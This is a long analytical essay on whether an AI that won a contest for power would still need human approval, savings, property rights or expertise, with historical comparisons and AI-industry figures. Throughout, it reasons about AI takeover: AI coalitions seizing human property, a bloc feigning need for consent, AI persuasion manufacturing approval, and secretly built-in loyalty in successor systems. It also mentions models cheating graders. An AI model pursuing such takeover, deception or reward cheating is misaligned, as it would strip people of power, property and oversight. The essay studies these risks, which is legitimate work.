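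Kuziemko and Werker could not show that the aid changed any votes, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* adds voting records from 1960 to 2015 and finds that the United States gave more aid to allies that voted with it. A country that refused could also lose American aid, as Yemen did after it declined to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

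The 2006 study pools the Cold War with the decade after it, so it can't show whether the price of a vote fell when the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States clearly still wanted council votes after the collapse. Before it invaded Iraq in 2003, it reportedly promised rotating members rich rewards for their support. No other country was close to it in strength at the time, but it still wanted other countries' bases, troops and money. An AI victor would have a similar reason to seek outsiders' approval only if it still needed something they controlled.

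### African governments after the Soviet collapse

During the Cold War, the governments of poor countries could also sell their allegiance. Western donors might threaten to cut off a dictator who refused to hold elections, but the threat was hard to believe while they wanted to keep him out of the Soviet camp. Dunning (2004) argues in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* that the Soviet collapse made such threats believable. He reanalyzed data on sub-Saharan African countries from 1975 to 1997 and found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War.

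*Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), using data from 1973 to 2010, similarly found that aid on average made democratic change less likely during the Cold War but not afterward. The exception was dictators of particular strategic importance, who could still use aid to resist change. Donors presumably still valued their cooperation for purposes other than the Cold War.

Mkandawire (2010) agrees that African governments could no longer play one donor off against another once the rivalry ended, but he also attributes their weakness to falling export prices, debt and the loss of private lending. Some of those problems began years before the Soviet Union broke up, so the changes after 1991 probably overstate how much these governments had gained from having a second superpower compete for their support.

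This bargaining power had belonged mainly to rulers, and their subjects may have gained from its loss. A dictator could sell his country's allegiance and keep much of the payment. AI blocs might likewise buy approval from whoever could deliver it, such as a president, a party leader or the owner of a popular news network. Most people would then receive little for their approval during the contest, so they would have less to lose when it ended.

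### World opinion and segregated schools

Competition for approval can also benefit people with little power. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The Justice Department had supported the Black families who brought the case. *Brown as a Cold War Case* (Dudziak, 2004) reports that the department's briefs gave only one reason for the government's involvement, that segregation harmed American foreign relations. The department warned that discrimination provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly countries doubt America's commitment to democracy.

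The government used the ruling immediately. Its radio station, Voice of America, broadcast the news to the world, and its information service planned to show a film in ninety countries of Black and white children going to school together.

But foreign audiences could respond only to what they saw. The Supreme Court set no deadline for integration, and southern states kept many schools segregated through placement rules that let officials decide whether each child could change schools. In 1957, newspapers around the world followed the crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, where President Eisenhower sent troops so that nine Black students could attend a white high school. Those newspapers did not cover the Court's later decisions upholding the placement rules. Dudziak concludes that the principle of *Brown* was enough to protect American prestige, even without integrated schools. An AI bloc competing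 for approval might similarly make only the concessions that outsiders would notice.

Briker and Driver (2022), in *Brown and Red*, agree that the Cold War influenced *Brown*, but argue that both sides invoked anticommunism. Segregationists, including dozens of governors and members of Congress and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, argued that integration would create the discord Moscow wanted and that it imposed a communist style of central government. Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore did not settle what the United States should do about segregation, because Americans disagreed about which policy would help them win.

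In *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), Dudziak calls the Cold War rivalry one critical factor in desegregation, alongside moral conviction and political pressure from Black Americans. She also acknowledges that accusations of communism damaged the civil rights movement and ruined activists' lives.

Her book *Cold War Civil Rights* also traces the declining influence of foreign affairs on civil rights policy, as the review *When Interests Diverge* notes. The decline came in the later 1960s, when the Vietnam War increasingly dominated foreign opinion of the United States. The Cold War lasted another two decades, so approval can lose its value to a rival before the rivalry ends if the audience's attention moves elsewhere. The legal gain lasted longer, since *Brown* was still law after the Soviet Union dissolved.

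### Obedience without approval

Even a ruler with no foreign enemies needs taxes paid and orders carried out. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) begins from the fact that dictators have always relied on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Power is spread through society partly because any of these groups can refuse to cooperate.

Forethought expects advanced AI to remove that constraint. Robot soldiers could obey a single person. AI officials could run the government and track its opponents, and AI workers could keep the economy going through a general strike. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped him seize power. Forethought estimates that an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 if each used no more computing than a human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that expanding production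 could cut the cost of running a humanoid robot from about $18 an hour now to less than $1.

These forecasts assume AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They mostly concern a person who uses obedient AI to take over a country. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI victor, which could supply its own soldiers and officials.

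The value of approval to a ruler depends on the cost of the force it replaces. Suppose a ruler wants to collect taxes from a million people. If they approve of the ruler, 95% pay without being chased, compared with 60% if they don't. Collecting from each of the others costs $1,000 in police and court time. Approval therefore saves the ruler $350 million, the cost of collecting from 350,000 people. If AI cuts that cost to $10 a person, approval saves only $3.5 million. If the ruler no longer wants their taxes, approval saves nothing on collection.

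The figures are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether the ruler has a rival. Approval that produces obedience stays valuable after the rivalry ends, until the ruler can replace the people who obey. If Cotra is right that a few thousand workers might eventually be enough, a victor could seek their approval and ignore everyone else's.

A victor that no longer needed human labor might still want people not to sabotage its power lines. If people approved of it, it could put less effort into guarding the lines. Fear would also deter sabotage, though, and better surveillance would reduce the effort that approval saved. Approval could remain useful in this way after robots replaced human workers, but probably not for long if the same robots could also stand guard.

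The rivalry could speed up this replacement. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads military officials to rush to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Rivalry could make outsiders' approval more valuable while making a ruler less dependent on his own people's.

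Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers. If robot soldiers obeyed only a lawfully elected government, a ruler would still have to win elections even with no people in the army. That protection depends on who can alter the robots. Forethought warns that an AI company's chief executive could have AI systems secretly build loyalty to him into their successors, including those that later controlled weapons.

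### Why the Buyids kept the caliph

Some victors have kept a source of legitimacy after taking away its power. In 945, Ahmad ibn Buya, a military commander from northern Iran, entered Baghdad, the seat of the Abbasid caliphs. The caliph, whom most Sunni Muslims accepted as the head of their community, named him chief emir, or supreme commander. Within weeks, Ahmad deposed the caliph and replaced him with a cousin. But he kept the office of caliph, and his family, the Buyids, recognized Abbasid caliphs until they lost Baghdad in 1055. The Seljuk Turks who replaced the Buyids kept the caliphs too.

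The caliphs controlled very little. Even before the Buyids arrived, the chief emir took all the revenues of the empire and decided how much the "powerless caliph" could spend, according to the Encyclopaedia Iranica. In 972, a Buyid ruler demanded money from the caliph for a holy war. The caliph answered that all he had left was the mention of his name in Friday prayers, and offered to give that up too. He eventually sold his clothes and furniture to raise the money.

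The Buyids were Shia, while many of their subjects were Sunni and respected the caliph, so his recognition made their rule easier to accept. It also mattered within the ruling family, because the Buyid lands were a federation of principalities under related princes who often disagreed about which of them was senior. A title from the caliph supported a prince's claim, and princes advertised these titles on their coins. Bilgin's *Buyid Coins as an Instrument of Political Legitimacy* examines how competing emirs used coins to assert their right to rule.

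The caliph could not prevent war between rulers who took their titles from him, but he could make the result look proper. In the 970s, one Buyid prince overthrew his cousin, had him executed and received new honors from the caliph.

The Abbasid caliph's weakness made him safer to keep. Medieval chroniclers report that Ahmad considered installing a Shia caliph instead, until an adviser warned him that his soldiers would believe in a Shia caliph and would kill Ahmad if that caliph told them to. They did not believe in the Abbasid caliph and would kill him if Ahmad gave the order. The chroniclers may have embellished the story, but the adviser's reasoning is sound, because a source of legitimacy is risky for a ruler if his own soldiers would obey it.

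Some conquerors did not need the caliph's approval. When the Mongols captured Baghdad in 1258, they killed him. They already had their own rule that supreme authority belonged to the descendants of Genghis Khan.

### The emperor under the shoguns

For most of the period between 1192 and 1868, military rulers called shoguns governed Japan in the emperor's name. The last dynasty of shoguns, the Tokugawa, took power in 1603 after more than a century of civil war. In 1615, they issued rules requiring the emperor to devote himself to learning. By the eighteenth century, the land they gave him yielded less than 1% as much rice as their own estates. For more than two centuries, emperors hardly ever left the palace grounds in Kyoto.

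The emperor's most useful political act was to appoint each new shogun. The appointment gave the head of the Tokugawa family a rank that none of the roughly 260 other lords could claim, even those with large armies. This made a challenge harder to justify, although the Tokugawa also relied on their own army and held the lords' families hostage in the capital.

The arrangement helped to bring the Tokugawa down, because it preserved an authority that others respected and a rival could capture. In January 1868, rebellious lords seized the palace gates and had the young emperor announce that he was taking back power. Many lords who might have defended the shogun hesitated to fight the emperor's banner.

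These examples don't show how often victors keep such figures, because they are famous partly for having lasted. Many conquerors abolished the dynasties they defeated.

### Would a coalition of AIs need a figurehead?

A victorious coalition of AIs might also disagree about which member should lead. If the members could inspect one another well enough to verify their intentions, they would have less reason to fear betrayal. But they could still disagree, since each might sincerely believe it was the best choice.

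The AIs could choose a leader without people, by a random draw or a vote weighted by computing power, provided they could all verify the result. If they merged into a single successor, there would be no separate leaders to choose between. Human approval would help only if the AIs already treated it as a reason to accept one leader over another, perhaps because each had begun under a human government and based its claim to authority on that.

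If the AIs couldn't verify one another, they might want a human institution to settle disputes between them, because it would be too weak to take over. But like the caliph under the Buyids, it would also be too weak to enforce its decisions, so it would help only when none of the AIs had much to gain by ignoring it.

Even a coalition that wanted a figurehead would need very few people. The Buyids needed one caliph and the Tokugawa needed one emperor, along with enough relatives to provide successors. If the figurehead's authority depended on popular belief, the AIs would also have to keep a population that believed in it, but they wouldn't need one if the figurehead served only to settle disputes among the AIs.

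### A victor trained to value consent

A developer might train an AI to value human consent for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. The AI would then refrain from some actions because people objected to them, even if nobody could stop it. Because approval would be one of the AI's goals, neither the defeat of its last rival nor cheaper robots would make approval less valuable to it.

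An AI that valued people's consent would have to ask what they wanted and accept some answers it considered foolish. People would then have a veto even if they contributed nothing to its output or security. An AI that only wanted people to be healthy and safe might look after them without asking.

How much the veto protected people would depend on what the AI counted as consent. If a high approval rating were enough, the AI could control the news, frighten people into agreeing or change who was allowed to answer. It might also persuade people to accept almost anything, since Forethought expects advanced AI to surpass human experts at persuasion. A useful form of consent would require people to understand the choice and be able to refuse without being punished, but it is harder to train an AI to respect that than to seek approval.

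An AI whose goal requires human approval might also be less likely to win. On Gan's figures for competing AI labs, if a bloc started level with its rival and lost a year waiting for approval, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 29%. The drop would be smaller if the bloc needed approval only for major decisions, or if people had agreed in advance to what it could do in an emergency. Some of the delay might also be worthwhile, because workers and neutral governments would have more reason to help a bloc that they could still refuse after it won. But they would need to be able to tell whether a bloc was only pretending that it would still need their approval, as a bloc short of recruits would have strong reason to do.

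## Would a victor still need human capital, or respect it?

A bloc that wants more data centers than its own income can pay for has to persuade people to lend it money or buy its shares. The steel, electricity and labor that go into a data center can't also go into houses or cars, so somebody has to consume less. The money people choose to lend or invest this way is new saving, and they can withhold it.

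An existing title is a legal claim to something that already exists, such as land, shares or a finished data center. The people who paid for the data center have already spent their money and can't withdraw it. Their title earns them income only while others respect it.

### What AI companies are borrowing in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. Over twelve months, they had $62 billion in cash left after investing, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the quarter.

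Borrowing covers part of the gap. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is increasingly likely to spread.

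Not all of this money is new saving. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, describes deals in which a cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which then commits to buying computing power from that company. The same dollars can count as an investment and later as revenue, although savers have put in no more money.

Savers probably gain from the competition for their money. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be helping to push up global real interest rates.

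A loan mostly gives the borrower time. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". Suppose a company has $100 billion a year to spare and wants data centers costing $300 billion. It could pay for them from its income over three years, or borrow $200 billion and order them all now. Without the loan, the last data centers would arrive two years later, a delay that a victor could tolerate more easily than a bloc in a close race.

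Speed has some value without a rival, though, because even a company with no competitors would rather start earning in 2027 than in 2029. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modeled data center finances and found that getting a center running quickly matters more to returns than energy costs or tax breaks.

### How much of the demand comes from racing?

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each company ignores how its spending hurts the others' chances, so together they invest an estimated 1.5 times or so the level best for society, or about three times if demand for AI responds less to price.

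On those figures, between a third and two thirds of the investment is excess caused by racing. For the four companies' spending in 2026, that would be roughly $240 billion to $490 billion. This is only a rough guide to how much spending would disappear without a rival, because a company with no competitors might build even less than society wanted in order to keep its prices high.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the race to develop new models, finding that companies invest too little in it. But it also finds that when a version of a model loses market share, four fifths of the loss goes to newer versions from other companies. Developers may therefore be investing largely to take customers from one another, even if users benefit enough to justify more investment.

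There is also plenty of ordinary customer demand for cloud computing. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and Microsoft's grew by 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. A company with customers waiting would build more data centers even without a race.

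Wachter and Wachter treat the investment as evidence of what companies expect AI to do. They calculate that if companies expect the last dollar they invest only to break even, productivity should soon rise by a factor of about 2.7. Racing would make this an overestimate, because a company afraid of falling behind might accept an expected loss. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' spending as partly defensive, since those that don't invest may lose customers and partnerships with AI developers.

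A third is a reasonable guess for the share due to racing, but the figure could be much higher or lower. The rest might not survive an AI victory either. Companies expect profits because people and businesses will pay for AI, but a victor that could take what it wanted wouldn't need paying customers.

### What could a victor do with people's savings?

A victor with robot factories could reinvest its own output. Extra resources would still help it grow faster, but people could lend it only what they controlled. If the victor already ran the mines and power plants, people's money would be a claim on goods that the victor produced.

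Suppose that after the contest the victor controls 60% of the world's output and people control 40%, of which they save a quarter. Their savings are 10% of world output, which is well worth borrowing. If the victor's output doubles every year and people's output stays the same, people's savings will be less than 2% of world output after three years. The victor might still accept their savings, but it would have little reason to offer much for them.

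### Why would a borrower with an army repay?

A bloc that borrowed heavily to win would also have to decide whether to repay. Economists have studied this problem in governments, which often control the courts and soldiers that would have to enforce the debt.

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, argue that lenders cap what they will lend a country according to how much a default would hurt it, for example by cutting off future loans. That threat doesn't always prevent default. By the end of 1935, during the Great Depression, Latin American borrowers had stopped paying full interest on 77% of the dollar loans that Americans held.

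Suppose a ruler owes 100 and nobody will lend to him again if he defaults. If another war comes, a new loan of 100 would raise his chance of keeping a kingdom worth 1,000 from 60% to 90%. That is worth 300 to him, or 200 after he repays the new loan. If he thinks another war is 80% likely, his credit is worth 160, so he pays the 100 he owes. If he thinks it is only 10% likely, his credit is worth 20, so he defaults.

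Bulow and Rogoff (1988) showed in *Sovereign Debt* that losing future credit may not deter even the ruler who expects a war. He could refuse to pay the 100, invest it, and spend it on soldiers when the war came. He would then have at least as much money as a new loan would have given him, and nothing to repay.

Bulow and Rogoff proved that this reasoning applies very generally. If a country can still hold savings abroad after defaulting, at some point it does better to stop paying and use the money as its own insurance. Lenders can foresee this, so they won't lend just because a country has a reputation for repaying. They need some direct way to punish default, such as seizing the borrower's foreign assets or obstructing its trade. Bulow and Rogoff allow that a borrower may also find it costly to replace its current lenders, but then it will repay only up to that cost.

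The economists Cole and Kehoe replied that a default may damage trust in the borrower's other dealings. In their model, this risk can support large debts, provided the borrower has other partners whose trust it needs.

A victor would have no further war to borrow for, and no foreign court could seize its assets. If people still ran its mines or repaired its power lines, they might refuse to work for a bloc that had cheated its lenders. If it no longer needed their labor, the only partners who could punish it might be the other members of its coalition.

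### Kings, financiers and a parliament

Philip II of Spain stopped paying his Genoese bankers in 1575 while fighting rebels in the Low Countries. The bankers stopped transferring money to his army there, and in 1576 unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp. The next year he agreed to repay much of what he owed, and the Genoese resumed lending. He needed both their money and their network for moving it across Europe, and silver saved in Spain could not replace that network.

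The French crown prosecuted its financiers after wars ended. In 1661, two years after making peace with Spain, Louis XIV's government set up a special court to try the people who had lent it money and collected its taxes. The government accused them of profiteering and used the fines to recover or cancel much of what it had paid or promised them. Another court followed in 1716, soon after the War of the Spanish Succession. It fined more than 4,000 people a total of about 220 million livres, though the crown collected much less.

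Peace wasn't the only reason for these courts. The crown had huge debts, and each court followed a change in who governed France. France was at war again within a few years of each one, so its rulers can hardly have thought they were done borrowing. But they chose to attack their lenders when they needed them least.

When the wars against Napoleon ended in 1815, the British government owed about twice the country's annual income. It did not fight another great power until the 1850s, but it paid the interest throughout. In 1821 it even returned to the gold standard at the prewar rate, which made the debt more expensive to repay.

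Unlike the French financiers, many British lenders could vote, and some sat in the Parliament that set taxes and approved the budget. A government that defaulted would have taken money from the people who kept it in office, whereas much of its revenue came from taxes on everyday goods, which fell heavily on people without a vote. People who had lent to an AI victor would be in a similar position only if they still had some control over what it did.

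### Could property survive without new lending?

A bloc that still has to borrow has a reason to respect existing property rights, because savers who saw it seize one data center would hesitate to finance the next. Once it stopped needing their savings, people would need some other protection for their property.

Robin Hanson suggests that AIs might keep the peace among themselves by relying on the same law that protects people's property. If the same rules covered both, an AI that seized a person's land would weaken its own claim to a power plant. Many of the first AIs to own property would presumably have bought it from people, so denying that people could own things would also cast doubt on those purchases.

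Matthew Barnett adds that AIs will also age, as better models make them obsolete. An obsolete AI might have savings but no longer be able to earn much or defend itself. It would therefore want a rule against robbing the weak, and people might benefit from the same rule. Barnett compares this with people over 80. Younger people could easily take their property, but if society allowed that, everyone else would wonder whether they were next.

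He also thinks theft may be unnecessary. If the law allowed a very capable AI to own property, it could become rich by selling its work, without the expense and danger of a takeover that might fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AIs could respect one another's property without respecting people's. A farmer who takes a hen's eggs doesn't get a reputation among his neighbors as a thief. Likewise, AIs could agree on what belonged to each of them and leave people out.

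Some writers expect AIs to have ways of building trust that people lack, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a successor that both trust. An AI that could check whether another was planning to rob it wouldn't have to judge the other's intentions by how it treated people. People couldn't join these arrangements because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them.

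Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions. They predict that the humans living there would soon hold nearly all the power despite those laws.

The hen is an imperfect comparison, because hens never owned the farm or sold the farmer his land. People start out owning almost everything, including the computers that AIs run on, so the AIs' own property claims would trace back to people. But the AIs could avoid relying on that history by agreeing that each would keep what it held on a certain date. Barnett's point about obsolete AIs has a similar weakness, since a rule could protect old AIs without protecting people.

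### How much would theft put at risk?

The strength of the shared-law argument depends on how much people own and how much robbing them would frighten the AIs. Suppose a coalition of AIs could take everything people have, but its members might then stop trusting one another and destroy half of all property in the resulting conflict.

If people own 10 out of a total of 100, theft gains the coalition 10 and puts 50 at risk, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 20%. If people own 1, the chance has to be below 2%. If they own 90, theft is worthwhile even if a breakdown is certain, because the AIs end up with 50 instead of 10.

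Judging by these invented numbers, people's property would be safest once it was a small share of all property. It would be most tempting to seize at the beginning, when people owned nearly everything, so an early victory might be especially dangerous for owners. Even a small share would be worth taking if the AIs could verify one another's intentions well enough to make a breakdown very unlikely, or if they had merged into a single successor with no other AIs to frighten.

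### Who would own capital after human-level AI?

Writers have also debated what would happen if property remained secure. In December 2024, the blogger L Rudolf L argued that capital would matter more than ever once AI could replace human labor. Owners could then buy results directly instead of having to find and persuade talented people. People with only their work to sell would lose both their income and their chance of becoming rich.

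*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published a year later by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless something stops it. Most economists thought Piketty was wrong about the past. When machines need workers, adding machines makes workers scarcer, so wages rise and each new machine earns less. If robots can do the work, the owners of capital can keep adding machines without running short of workers, and Piketty could be right about the future.

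Wealth would then depend heavily on how much each owner had at the start and how much they saved. At a return of 10% a year, a family that saved 90% of its income would increase its wealth by 9% a year, and a family that saved half, by 5%. If they started with equal wealth, the first would be more than six times as rich as the second after 50 years. Trammell and Patel favor steep taxes on capital, which countries would have to coordinate so that owners didn't avoid them by moving their wealth.

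The same arithmetic applies to AIs if they can own property and don't need to consume. Suppose people begin with 90% of all capital and save half their income, while AIs begin with 10% and save everything. At the same 10% return, the AIs would own half of all capital after about 47 years. People would be about ten times as rich as when they started, but their share would keep shrinking. A patient AI might accept this route to wealth, but one that could seize everything at once would avoid a wait of nearly half a century.

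Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that Trammell and Patel take for granted that human property rights will survive in a world where AIs are better than people at everything. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had argued in January 2025 that owning capital would not stop people from losing power. Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of the capital of their time, but merchants and industrialists built new kinds of wealth and eventually overtook them.

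The aristocrats' decline was often comfortable, and many of their descendants still own land. The aristocrats could also marry into the new industrial families or join their companies, which people couldn't do so easily with AIs. The comparison therefore supports Millidge's claim about power better than a prediction that people would lose everything.

### A claim on the victor

Suppose people own a data center that earns $10 billion a year, and the victor's robots run and guard it. If the victor stopped honoring their ownership, the data center would work just as well and the victor would keep the money. Their ownership adds nothing to the victor's output or security, so it has no lasting value in the sense used here. The victor might still pay the owners because of a promise, concern for people or fear of how other AIs would react.

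But if the owners could stop the data center from running, the victor might pay them for access even if no court recognized their title. The same is true of new saving. A country that still ran its own copper mines after the contest could lend the victor copper or refuse to. Its savings would be worth paying for until the victor opened enough mines of its own, found a substitute for copper or took the country's mines by force.

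## Would a victor still need human data and know-how?

A country that supplies a victor with copper can later refuse to supply more, but people can sell or withhold their knowledge only before they hand it over. Once a doctor has taught an AI to read X-rays, for example, the doctor can't take the lesson back, and the AI's developer can copy it to every other system it runs.

Even if a victor still needs human knowledge, selling it is awkward. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. AI companies mostly avoid this problem by paying experts for their time.

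A buyer also needs fewer people for know-how than for labor. A bloc with 10,000 broken transformers has to pay for 10,000 repairs, but it might need only a few good teachers to learn how to repair transformers. An electrician who refuses to teach loses the fee, and the refusal protects nobody's job unless all the other electricians refuse too.

A victor might still want new work from experts, or skills that nobody has written down. It would already have copies of most books and websites, whatever happened to their authors. What people know about the rival's plans and weaknesses would be of little use once the rival was gone.

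### What AI companies pay for expertise

*Feeding the machine*, which The Verge published in December 2025, cites a rough estimate from investors and people in the industry that AI developers spent more than $10 billion on training data that year, nearly all of it by about five companies. Two of the largest suppliers are Surge AI and Scale AI. In 2024, Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion and Scale $870 million.

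Mercor, a younger supplier, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop AI models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the lawyers, doctors and other experts who do the work, or about $400 million in those six months. Its chief executive says its network has more than five million experts (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Divided equally, the $400 million would be about $80 each, so a small minority probably earned most of it.

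Developers spend far more on computing than on human data. In research for Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces for training its models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

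A simulated workplace might be a copy of a spreadsheet program where the model must build a table of sales by region. A grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to create. For work that a program can't easily check, experts list what a good answer contains. One OpenAI list, for a medical question about an unresponsive neighbor, gives the model credit for advising a pulse check, CPR and 17 other things. Refining a list like this can take ten hours or more.

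These tasks lose their value as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, so developers want it to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at first. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time. Experts then have to invent a harder one. The Information's *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* describes a linguist who found three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do, but only one or two a week that its successor, GPT-5, couldn't. According to Longreads, each training job will last only until the machine can imitate the worker.

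Foody argues that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve. He says no model has built-in knowledge of how a job gets done or how a particular company does it. He has an obvious interest in this being true, but spending has so far risen. It could keep rising even if each expert's knowledge quickly lost its value, as long as developers kept moving on to new occupations.

### Are developers paying to beat one another?

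Prices are the best evidence that rivalry makes developers pay more for human data. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a task costs about four or five times as much if the buyer is the only developer allowed to use it. The model learns the same thing either way, so the extra money pays for keeping the task from competitors.

Part of the extra price presumably compensates the supplier for sales it gives up. But a developer wouldn't pay it unless shutting out the others was worth at least that much. A victor would have nobody to shut out, so at least three quarters of the price of an exclusive task is contest value. This calculation doesn't apply to shared tasks. If every developer buys the same one, none of them gains a lead, though each might fall behind by not buying it.

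Developers also worry about what their suppliers could reveal. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Google planned to leave Scale because rival developers feared leaks of strategic and technical information. Demand at a competing supplier, Handshake, tripled overnight. Some major customers later returned to Scale, at least partly, so the fear of leaks didn't make its services useless to them. Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a security breach, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

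Suppliers have little reason to take sides, because they earn more by serving both. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and win customers there, including Chinese AI developers. But whatever a supplier sells to both sides gives neither an advantage over the other.

Some demand for human data and know-how also has little to do with the race. Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from model developers by 2030, as it sells more to AI startups and to large companies outside the AI industry. This is only a sales forecast, but a bank would still want an agent that followed its rules even if only one company made AI.

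Much of what experts now teach AI is how to satisfy human clients, such as what a lawyer expects in a brief. A victor might have no human clients. If it also didn't care about people, it wouldn't need these lessons, even if it had no other way to learn them.

Withholding know-how is difficult in any case. Some companies won't give AI developers records of how their work gets done, so developers hire people who used to work there, as *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes. Even if a company keeps its files private, it can't easily stop thousands of former employees from explaining how they did their jobs.

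### Learning without human teachers

AI has kept improving despite two problems that once gave people reason to hope it would always depend on fresh human writing. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the public stock of human text between 2026 and 2032. Another study that year showed that models degraded when researchers trained each generation only on the previous one's output, an effect known as model collapse. Developers avoid collapse by keeping human data in the mix and discarding bad output, and they now get much of their improvement from smaller sets of tasks with checkable answers.

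In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and beat the strongest chess program of the time. Chess suits this method because the rules determine who has won.

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied a similar method to reasoning. It rewarded a model called R1-Zero for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems but gave it no human examples of how to reason. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. A few months later, a system called Absolute Zero Reasoner went further by writing its own programming problems, which a computer checked by running the code. It did better than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

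Both systems still depended on human knowledge, because they began with models that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. They show only that a developer can do without new human lessons in some subjects. But a victor would have the same writing and wouldn't have to pay for it again.

Some of the expert work that developers buy today helps them buy less later. Barber and Denain report that developers save a model's successful attempts at a task and use them as examples for further training. A single human-made task can produce many training examples that no person wrote.

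Automatic checking works less well where success is hard to define. Running a program shows whether it works, but no similar test can establish that a legal brief is good. Models also cheat, for instance by looking up the solution, and suppliers have to revise their graders many times to prevent this. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist quoted in *Feeding the machine*, says the need for human data would fall as models improved if the developers' hopes were right. However, spending on that data was still rising in late 2025.

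A physical test can sometimes replace an expert's opinion. A victor that wanted a better battery could build a thousand designs and measure them. That might be slower and more expensive than asking a battery engineer, but without a rival the victor would be in less of a hurry. The engineer's advice would then be worth no more than the time and money it saved on experiments.

### The people who keep the chip plants running

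Unwritten know-how may be the hardest kind to replace. In his debate with Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

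If he is right, the workers have a lot to bargain with. For example, if AI chips last five years and restarting the plants takes ten, a victor that lost the workers would lose most of its computing power before it could make new chips.

Cotra gives two replies. AI companies could train their systems on this knowledge before the workers were gone, because automating the work would be profitable. Or AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

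Cotra and Lee also disagree about how profitable automation would be. Lee suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to deal with breakdowns. Replacing them would save wages but might not produce many more chips. Cotra answers that TSMC, the main Taiwanese chipmaker, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, which would create strong pressure to build new plants that didn't depend on scarce experts. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable. He also allows that some AI might already have the information the others needed.

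The American nuclear weapons program once had to recover a lost manufacturing process. Until 1989, one of its plants made a secret material code-named Fogbank. About a decade later, the government wanted more, but it had few records of the process and almost all the experienced staff had left. It spent $69 million on the resulting problems. Engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity that modern methods removed from one of the ingredients. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

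Neither interviewing those workers nor recording everything they did would have revealed the secret. Experiments did reveal it, which supports Cotra's second reply, but they took years for a single material. A chip takes hundreds of steps to make, so Lee's estimate of decades isn't absurd for people working without AI. An AI that ran many experiments at once might be much faster, though it would still have to wait for each batch of chips to be made.

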